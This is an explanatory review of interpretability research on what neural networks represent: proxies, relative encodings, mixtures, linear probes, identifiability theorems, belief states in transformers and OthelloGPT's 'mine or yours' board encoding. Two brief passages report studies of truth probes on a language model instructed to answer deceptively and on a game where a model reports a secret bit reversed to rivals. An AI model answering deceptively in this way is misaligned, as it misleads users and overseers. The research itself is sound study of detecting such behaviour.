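# What neural networks track in place of the variables people expect: proxies, relative encodings and mixtures

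## What it means for a network to track a variable

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network repeatedly receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody specifies which quantities the network should compute between input and output. For example, an engineer can train a network to name the animal in a photograph by supplying photographs and names, and the trained network may rely on the animal's outline, its fur or the grass behind it.

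Researchers who examine a neural network usually expect to find certain quantities in it. Many of these are latent variables, which are quantities in the process that generated the data but do not appear in the data, such as the illness behind a list of symptoms. The observations often do not determine a latent variable's value. The most that any predictor can then compute is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process, given the observations so far. For example, a doctor who puts influenza at 70% and a common cold at 30% has a belief state about the patient.

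A network tracks a variable when some signal inside it varies with that variable. Quantities in the world are correlated, so a signal that varies with one usually varies with others too. A signal's candidate variables are the quantities it might be tracking.

### Activations, directions and features

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A list of 768 activations can also be pictured as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products shows how far the point lies along the direction. A single neuron corresponds to a direction in which every other neuron's weight is zero.

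Directions matter because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more variables than they have neurons by giving each variable a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared directions found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the best-matching neurons, their meanings had almost nothing in common. There is good evidence that some variables correspond to directions, but not that all of them do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the idea as an approximation with known counterexamples.

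The word "feature" has two uses in this literature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) use it for properties of the input, such as the colour, shape and texture of an object in an image. Researchers who study the internals of networks more often use it for something inside the network, either a variable that the network represents or the direction that carries that variable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) connect this confusion to philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal) and its content (the outside condition that the signal stands for).

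Researchers define a feature inside a network in different ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, 2022) considers counting something as a feature if a large enough model would have a neuron dedicated to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the activations a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the structure must both predict a concept and have a causal effect on it. Under any of these definitions, a researcher can find the structure that carries a representation and still be wrong about what it represents.

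### Proxies, relative encodings and mixtures

The core variable is the one that defines a task as people intend it. A network can do well in training without tracking this variable, or while tracking it in a form people don't expect.

A network may track a proxy, a variable it uses in place of the expected one because the two agree on most or all of the training data. Someone who assumes a shop is open because its windows are lit relies on a proxy, and will be wrong when the lights are on for cleaners after closing. A proxy is a shortcut if it is easy to extract and fails when it no longer correlates with the intended variable. The usual example is a network that classifies images by texture where people would use shape.

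A network may also hold the expected facts in a relative encoding, one defined by reference to a changing viewpoint. A note written on Thursday that reads "back tomorrow" conveys the same thing as "back on Friday" to a reader who knows when it was written. But across many such notes, no single word always means Friday. In the board game Othello, "my disc or yours" is a relative encoding of "black or white".

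A mixture is an internal signal that depends on several latent variables at once. For example, the "feels like" temperature in a winter weather forecast combines air temperature and wind. A low figure may come from very cold air or from strong wind on a milder day, and it is impossible to tell which from the figure alone.

A relative encoding doesn't harm the network as long as the network also has access to the viewpoint, but a shortcut can make a good classifier useless when conditions change.

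### The tools

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's activations to predict a variable. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations *h* at one layer, labels each input with the variable's value, and chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* predicts the label. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe also predicts well on inputs not used to fit it, the variable is decodable from that layer.

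The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of a probe's success. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the variable is present than to a random case in which it is absent. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 is a ranking that is almost perfectly reversed. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that flipping the sign of a score with AUROC *a* gives one with AUROC 1 − *a*. A probe at 0.02 therefore carries as much information about the label as a probe at 0.98, but its scores have to be read in reverse.

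In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input, replaces some of its activations with those from a "source" input, lets the remaining layers run, and checks how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the method formally, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an arithmetic example. The base input is 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and a 1 carries over. The source input is 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If two particular features hold the carried digit, copying them from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the 1 is no longer added. An answer of 77 would mean that the copied activations held the whole source sum, and an unchanged 42 would give no evidence that they affect the answer.

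A sparse autoencoder, unlike probes and interchange interventions, does not need a researcher to propose a variable first. It is trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, *h ≈ Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *z*. Afterwards a researcher looks at the inputs on which each direction is active and tries to name it. Joshi and colleagues stress that several different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well, which is the weak point of this procedure. A direction that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the particular dictionary that was learned more than the network itself.

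### Why decoding a variable does not show that the network uses it

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers depend on it. The activations may hold information left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up a correlate of the variable it was supposed to read.

The clearest demonstration comes from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision network on images of one to ten black rectangles and squares until it counted them without mistakes. The network splits each image into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and computes its answer from one extra list that summarizes the image. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing an object recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an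 image with a different count did not change the network's answer.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes on the object patches did poorly, but moving one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the image still showed only one object. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still passing count information from the patches to the summary, and that this has stopped by the final layers. The evidence comes from one network on artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the interventions. That is enough to show that a network does not always use information a probe can decode, and the middle-layer results show that information can matter even when a probe fails to find it.

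Language models show the same gap between what can be decoded from them and what they use. On trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) recovered the right one from the final layer with 74% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared the 100 features that weighed most in the probe with the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive, and found 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe greatly changed the probe's reading but flipped 6%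 of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The same variable may be readable from more than one subspace of a network's activations. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) applied two standard methods to the language model BERT and found two different subspaces, each of which predicted a person's gender as accurately as the full activations did. One of the methods also left plenty of information about gender outside its subspace. It is therefore premature to assume that BERT has a single gender representation.

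Interventions also have limits. Removing a signal may change nothing because a duplicate elsewhere in the network takes over, and even when inserting the signal changes the output, there may be other routes to the same behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore sorts claims about features into six levels. These range from statistical presence in the activations, through recovery by a stated kind of decoder and then causal use, to an account that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Evidence from a probe alone supports claims only up to the second level.

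### Two variables that never disagree

Even a perfect intervention needs a hypothesis about what the signal stands for, and the training data may be unable to supply one. Let every input contain two binary variables, A and B, and let A be the correct answer. In the training data A and B happen always to be equal. Four rules then fit:

| A | B | In the training data? | "Answer A" | "Answer B" | "A and B" | "A or B" |
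|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Answer A" follows the core variable, "answer B" follows a proxy, and the other two rules are mixtures. These are the only four rules that fit the training data, because such rules can differ only on the two unseen combinations. All four have zero training error, and they also have zero test error if the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, as is usual. More data from that source would not help distinguish them.

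Aliasing occurs when two candidate variables agree on all the data used to train a network or fit a probe. The term is adapted from Jayabahu, who studied a game in which a language model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted only to ally conversations can therefore be described as a probe for either one, and even perfect accuracy on those conversations cannot show which description is right.

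A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it now receives. A shift that only makes inputs with A = B = 1 more common leaves all four rules perfect. But if A and B become independent and each equal 1 on half the inputs, the accuracy of "answer B" falls to 50%, which is chance level, and that of the two mixtures falls to 75%. On inputs where A and B always differ, "answer B" is always wrong, and its AUROC as a score for A is 0.

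Training still produces one particular network, which gives a definite output when A = 1 and B = 0. Hermann and Lampinen built a version of this case with images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was far more decodable than shape. The labels favoured neither feature, so something else must have caused the difference.

There are four main views of what networks end up representing and why. The first is that networks recover the hidden process behind the data, because sufficiently accurate prediction requires tracking that process's latent variables or a belief state over them. The second is that networks encode what they need for the next step of their task, in whatever form suits that step. The third is that networks keep the cue that is easiest to extract, whether or not it is the core variable. The fourth is that when several candidate variables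 agree on all the training data, training leaves open which of them a feature represents.

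## The view that networks recover the hidden process behind the data

According to the view that networks recover the hidden process behind the data, training for better prediction should push a network towards that process's latent variables, because observations help predict the future by giving evidence about the process that produces them. For example, a falling barometer and high cloud help predict tomorrow's weather because both are evidence of an approaching front. A network that forecasts well from such readings has to combine them somehow, and the most useful combination is an estimate of where the front is, even though no reading shows it.

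Two bodies of theory make the argument precise. Identifiability theory concerns how far a network's predictions determine its internal representation. At best, they determine it up to a change of coordinates. The theory of optimal prediction describes what a predictor needs to keep from the past. This is usually a belief about the hidden state, because observations rarely reveal the state itself.

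### What identical predictions imply

Most language models compute their output in the same way. The network turns the text so far, *x*, into a list of *M* activations, *f(x)*. Each token *y* (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of *M* numbers, *g(y)*, and the probability that *y* comes next is

*p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))*,

where the sum runs over every token *y′* in the vocabulary.

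*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) clearly states the central theorem about such models, which has several earlier versions. If two models with the same *M* assign exactly the same probability to every token after every text, and one of them meets a "diversity" condition, then there is an invertible matrix *A*, the same for every text, such that *f(x) = A f′(x)*, where *f* and *f′* are the two models' representations. The diversity condition requires that a model's text representations and the differences between its token vectors both spread over all *M* dimensions. This condition is mild, since the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the representation has dimensions.

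The proof uses the logarithm of *p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)*, where *y₀* is a fixed reference token. The sum in the denominator of each probability cancels, leaving *f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))*. If two models agree on all probabilities, this value is the same in both for every token. Equating the two models' values for *M* suitable tokens gives *M* linear equations in the *M* coordinates of *f(x)*, and solving them expresses *f(x)* as a fixed matrix times *f′(x)*.

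An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch and shear the space of activations, but it can't bend the space or merge two points. It can therefore change which neurons carry a variable without changing what a linear probe can recover. For example, suppose that one network has a separate unit for each of two latent variables, *z₁* and *z₂*, and that another has the units

*u₁ = z₁ + 0.5 z₂* and *u₂ = 0.5 z₁ + z₂*.

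Each unit in the second network mixes *z₁* and *z₂*, so *u₁* = 1 could come from *z₁* = 1 and *z₂* = 0, or from *z₁* = 0 and *z₂* = 2. But a linear probe on both units can recover the variables exactly, since *z₁* = (4/3)*u₁* − (2/3)*u₂* and *z₂* = (4/3)*u₂* − (2/3)*u₁*. The layer as a whole therefore preserves both variables, although someone who examined the units one at a time would conclude that the network had lost the distinction between them.

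Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, use this kind of result to explain why different language models show similar linear patterns. In many models, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. Their theorem also covers models of different sizes and models that fail the diversity condition, but the linear map then applies only to the part of the representation that affects the output. Components in directions the output layer ignores can differ arbitrarily. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points to a practical consequence for models that reason by feeding their own activations back in. These activations can drift in the ignored directions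 even if the model's next-token predictions are perfect.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem requires exactly equal predictions, which no two trained networks have. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. In their construction, each text representation lies closest to the vector of the token that the model predicts. In a second model, the same vectors belong to different tokens, and the text representations move along with them. Lengthening all the token vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. The text representations do not change, and no linear map connects those of one model to those of the other.

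Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some classifiers performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The theorem may therefore describe large networks better than small ones, but a network's size doesn't guarantee that the theorem describes it well.

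### From agreement between networks to agreement with the world

So far the theorems only compare networks with one another. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, use the term statistical identifiability when training the same model again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability also requires the representation to match the latent variables behind the data. A model can have the first without the second. If texture and shape agreed on every training image, all the networks might learn texture, and their representations would match one another perfectly without capturing shape.

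Getting from the first property to the second takes an assumption about how the data arose. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, supply one for language. They suppose that a set of discrete concepts *c*, such as topic and tone, generates both the text so far and the next token, and that the two are independent given the concepts. They also assume diversity, and that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts. Further conditions limit how much individual tokens can shift the probabilities of the concepts. A model that predicts the next token perfectly then has a representation of approximately this form:

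*f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b*.

The bracket lists the log probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the text. The network represents this probability distribution on a log scale, up to a linear map.

This result supports the view about as strongly as a theorem could, but its linear map is weaker than the one in the earlier theorem. *A* has a column for every combination of concept values. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, and a language model's representation has a few thousand dimensions, so *A* can't be invertible. A probe can still recover the individual concepts if the beliefs have a simpler structure, for instance if the concepts are independent given the text. For exact recovery, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which proves a closely related theorem, requires the stricter condition that the text leave no uncertainty about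 the latent variables.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't test it severely. In simulations with binary latents, linear classifiers recovered the latents more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theorem predicts. For real language models, they used 27 sets of word pairs, with the words in each pair differing in a single concept. They trained a classifier for each concept and found that its weights aligned with the difference between the paired representations for that concept, and much less with the differences for other concepts. But a classifier trained to separate the members of such pairs would tend to align with the difference between them whatever process had produced the representations.

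For continuous latents, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) analyzes networks that learn by predicting one representation from another. It proves that the best solution recovers the true latents up to a linear map plus a shift if the prediction errors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that varies in every direction and the predictions cover the whole latent space. The result depends mainly on the Gaussian assumption, because bending the latent space would make the errors non-Gaussian.

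Independent component analysis can sometimes undo the remaining linear mixing. It searches for directions whose values are statistically independent. If *z₁* and *z₂* in the example above are independent and not Gaussian, it can recover them from *u₁* and *u₂* without labels, though it doesn't determine which variable is which or whether a sign has flipped. Nelson and colleagues applied the method to a large network trained to fill in missing parts of microscope images of cells. It separated biological differences between the cells from differences between laboratory batches, which substantially improved how well the results carried over to new data. This evidence comes from real measurements, but the researchers already knew to look for these sources of variation.

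### What an optimal predictor has to keep

Identifiability theorems start from a network's predictions and work back to its representation, whereas the theory of belief states starts from the process that generates the data. Its standard setting is the hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The observer sees only the symbols.

Let *ηᵢ* be the observer's probability that the process is in state *i*, and let *Tᵢⱼ(x)* be the probability that a process in state *i* emits symbol *x* and moves to state *j*. The probability that the process emits *x* and ends up in state *j* is the sum of *ηᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x)* over all starting states *i*. Once the observer has seen *x*, Bayes' rule says to divide by the total probability of *x*:

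*η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σₖ Σᵢ ηᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)*.

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol, so the observer can forget everything else about the past.

Consider a process with two states, A and B. At each step it emits the symbol that matches its state ("a" or "b") with probability 0.8 and the other symbol with probability 0.2. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It helps to do the calculation in two stages, first taking account of the symbol and then of the possible switch:

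| Stage | Calculation | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any symbol | | 0.50 |
| After seeing "a" | 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.80 |
| After a possible switch | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| After seeing "a" again | 0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) | 0.92 |

If the second symbol had been "b", the belief in A would have fallen to 0.42 rather than returning to 0.5, because the more recent symbol is better evidence about the present state. Counting the symbols is therefore not enough for optimal prediction.

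In this process, the belief and the next-symbol probability determine each other. A belief of 0.92 in A means that the next symbol is "a" with probability 0.70, and no other belief gives that figure. A probe that finds the belief in a network has therefore also found the next-symbol probability, and can't show which of the two the network represents. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probability. Suppose a process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. To an observer who knows where the cycle starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. The observer's belief still depends on the first bit, because that bit helps determine the third.

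### Fractals in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of process and began the line of research on belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The residual stream is the running list of activations that a transformer keeps at each position in its input, and every layer adds something to it.

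In their first experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Updating on a symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and each symbol produces a different copy. Repeated updates nest these copies inside one another, so the beliefs that an optimal observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the symbols, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The regression's output closely reproduced the fractal.

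A regression with 64 input variables might produce an impressive picture even if the network contained little of that structure, so Shai and colleagues tested for this. The fractal appeared gradually over training, and the regression still worked when fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

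The Mess3 result doesn't show whether the transformer represented beliefs or next-symbol probabilities, because in Mess3 each determines the other. The second experiment distinguishes them better. It used the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can have 36 distinct beliefs about this process, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs fit the distances between the true beliefs with an *R²* (the share of variation explained, where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.95. For the distances between next-symbol probabilities, *R²* was 0.31.

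But the regression failed on the last layer and recovered the beliefs only from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues explain that a transformer can drop distinctions before it produces its output if they make no difference to the next symbol.

### One belief about everything, or one for each part

Most interesting processes have many hidden variables, and a network might hold one joint belief about all of them or a separate belief about each. For two hidden switches, each on or off, a joint belief assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. A factored belief has one number for each switch, the probability that it is on, and these two numbers are enough if the switches are independent. If the observer knows only that the switches match, the joint belief gives probability 0.5 to "both on" and 0.5 to "both off",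 whereas the factored belief puts each switch at 0.5 and loses the fact that they match.

The number of dimensions needed for a joint belief grows very quickly with the number of hidden processes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel, each with a state described by three numbers. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. They gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own token, so that nothing in an individual token revealed the five separate outputs.

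The trained transformers still learned a factored representation. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end it took 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 by the same measure, which is a fairer comparison than 242 because a few dimensions account for much of a joint belief's variation. Changing one hidden process at a time showed that each had its own nearly separate subspace of about two dimensions. Larger networks with 480 dimensions in the residual stream behaved similarly, so a lack of room does not explain the result.

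Factored beliefs lose no information here because the five processes are independent. Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. The correct belief after each token now has to blend the case where the token is genuine with the case where it is noise. This blending makes the beliefs about the five processes correlated, so a factored representation loses accuracy. The networks' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. They stayed there when there was little noise, but at higher noise levels they later expanded and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

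Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, a tendency to favour such solutions that does not come from the data alone. The experiment shows the order in which the networks learned, but the reason for that order is less clear. Tracking five separate beliefs probably gives most of the possible improvement in prediction and takes very few dimensions, while tracking the correlations between them adds less and is more complicated. Gradual training might therefore learn the separate beliefs first without any special preference for factoring. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, also tended towards factoring, though larger ones did so less cleanly.

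The factored geometry can show that the network separates the five hidden processes, but not whether it represents beliefs about their hidden states or just the probabilities of their next outputs. The experiment can't distinguish these because, in all five processes, each determines the other.

Factoring can reduce accuracy when hidden variables jointly shape each observation. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies an observer that infers one hidden variable from observations that depend on several. An observer that updates a separate belief about each variable does worse than one that tracks them jointly, and in some episodes more evidence makes it more confident in a wrong answer. A fully trained recurrent network matched the joint observer, while a network with fixed random internal connections and a trained readout did only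 as well as the observer with separate beliefs. Both networks were trained to reproduce the joint observer's beliefs, so the result shows that a network can go beyond separate beliefs when trained to, but not what next-token training would produce.

### Interacting agents

An observer can sometimes keep separate beliefs about agents that interact. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied simulated agents that respond to one another's actions. Each agent has a hidden memory state, and its actions are the other agent's inputs. The memories influence each other only through these actions, which an outside observer can see. Given the actions, the observer can update a belief about each agent separately. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs start out independent, they remain so.

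Transformers trained on the agents' combined behaviour used this structure. For a pair of agents, a linear probe recovered the correct belief about each one with an *R²* of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's next-token prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the new belief, so the output depends on that part of the activations. The method did not work on every process they tried.

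In another experiment, each agent passed its output to the next, as in the game of telephone. A joint belief over *N* agents needs up to 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while a factored one needs at most 8*N*. For five agents, these limits are 59,048 and 40. As in the earlier work, the beliefs that occur vary in fewer dimensions than the limits allow. Capturing 95% of the variation in joint beliefs took 19 dimensions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The transformers stayed within one dimension of the number for factored beliefs, which was much smaller.

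The advantage shrinks when the observer sees less. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on data that left out one agent's actions. Without those actions, which had kept the two beliefs separate, the correct belief about the pair becomes entangled. In theory, this raises the number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. The trained networks needed an average of 16 with both agents visible and 27 with one hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. Removing information from the data can therefore make a network's representation more complicated. Whether a network represents some part of the world separately depends on what its training data reveal, as well as on whether the world has such a part.

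### From small transformers to language models

The transformers in these experiments learned only from artificial sequences. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, asked whether ordinary language models do something similar. They gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The language models had to work out each process from the sequence alone, without further training. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs well, with a peak *R²* between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the language model and the process.

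Two of the four families of processes allowed a clear comparison between beliefs and next-letter probabilities. In both, the activations predicted the correct beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the probes were detecting information beyond those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also inserted beliefs from other sequences into the later layers, and the models' predictions shifted to match. But changing a belief usually also changes the next-letter probabilities, and the experiments don't show whether the additional information affects predictions beyond the next letter.

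Two other results are reasons for caution. The main model typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that sees only the last four or so letters, well short of full belief tracking. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more information than the output uses. Probes also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences with no long-range structure at all, so part of the high *R²* comes from the method. The remaining difference did follow the theory's predictions across processes.

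Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a different method to get closer to natural language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The active direction was the latent variable, which usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated.

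The probe reached an *R²* of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Jerpelea takes this as confirmation that transformers learn belief states in a more realistic setting, but the controls support a weaker conclusion. A second transformer was trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, so it could not learn the ring, yet it still reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of what the probe read was therefore evidence from the recent text about which direction was active. Only the remaining 0.08 or so reflects knowledge of how the variable moves, which a network needs to track a hidden process rather than just recognise a style of writing.

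In all these belief-state experiments, the researchers built the hidden process, or at least the part of it they tested, so they could calculate the correct belief. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. Ehrlich and colleagues describe finding beliefs without knowing the correct ones in advance as the pivotal next step. Known processes are also favourable test cases for the theory, which is about optimal prediction, because a small network can predict them almost optimally. Networks that predict planetary orbits, and the hypothesis that good outputs can come from "fractured" and "entangled" representations, raise the question of what happens when a network predicts well without recovering the hidden process.

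Even when a network predicts perfectly, the hidden process behind the data may not be unique. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint sequence of two signals can be described as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other, whether or not two agents produced it. There may also be several ways to divide the same data into parts, and which of them a transformer favours is an open question.

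## The view that networks encode what the task's next step needs

A predictor could encode the same hidden state in many ways. According to the view that networks encode what the task's next step needs, training favours whichever form the next computation can use most directly. For example, a driver at a junction needs to know whether to turn left or right. "East" is just as informative to a driver who knows which way the car is facing, but the driver has to convert it to left or right before turning.

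The argument for this view starts from how networks compute. A layer first takes weighted sums of its input activations, so it can immediately read any variable that lies along a direction. If a variable is only implicit in several others, the network has to use neurons to compute it. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce output errors, which doesn't favour the variables people would choose. The view therefore adds to the claim that a good predictor tracks the hidden state or a belief about it. It predicts that the network holds this information in the form its next step needs, and that the network may drop whatever the task doesn't require.

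Most of the evidence comes from board games and puzzles, where researchers can calculate the complete hidden state after every move.

### OthelloGPT

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the game starts with four discs on the central squares. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns those discs over to show the player's colour. A player with no such move must pass.

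Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. The best-known version, OthelloGPT, has eight layers and learned from about 20 million computer-generated games. Its input is a list of squares in the order they were filled, such as D3 followed by C5. The list doesn't show the colour of any disc, whose turn it is or which discs have been flipped. The program that generated the games picked at random from the legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, however good or bad the move is. OthelloGPT predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time.

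Li and colleagues fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

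Researchers also changed OthelloGPT's activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different board. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. OthelloGPT was therefore using something that the nonlinear probes could read.

### From black and white to mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped at even-numbered moves. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and the two patterns are the same from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Nanda therefore relabelled that player's discs as "mine" and the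 opponent's as "yours".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labellings systematically. Their linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 98.7% of nonlinear probes for black, white and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a similar network themselves and fitted linear probes with both sets of labels at each of its eight layers:

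| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The black-and-white probes do not improve with depth, and their 75% accuracy is close to what a probe would score if it knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares are occupied on average over a full game, so such a probe would score about 73%. Finding the empty squares is easy because a square stays occupied once a player has used it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a probe's score means little without knowing how well simple facts about the input already predict the same variable.

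### Why a linear probe misses the colour

The failure on colour follows from simple algebra. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours. Let *p* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour *c*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *p* | *c = m·p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
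| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose that a linear rule classifies a disc as black when *am + bp + k* is positive. For the rule to get both black cases right, *a + b + k* and *−a − b + k* must be positive, so their sum, 2*k*, must be positive. For it to get both white cases right, *−a + b + k* and *a − b + k* must be negative, so 2*k* must be negative. No linear rule can satisfy both conditions, so it can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, *m + p* − 1 is positive only when *m* and *p* are both +1, so this rule misclassifies only the black discs on white's turns.

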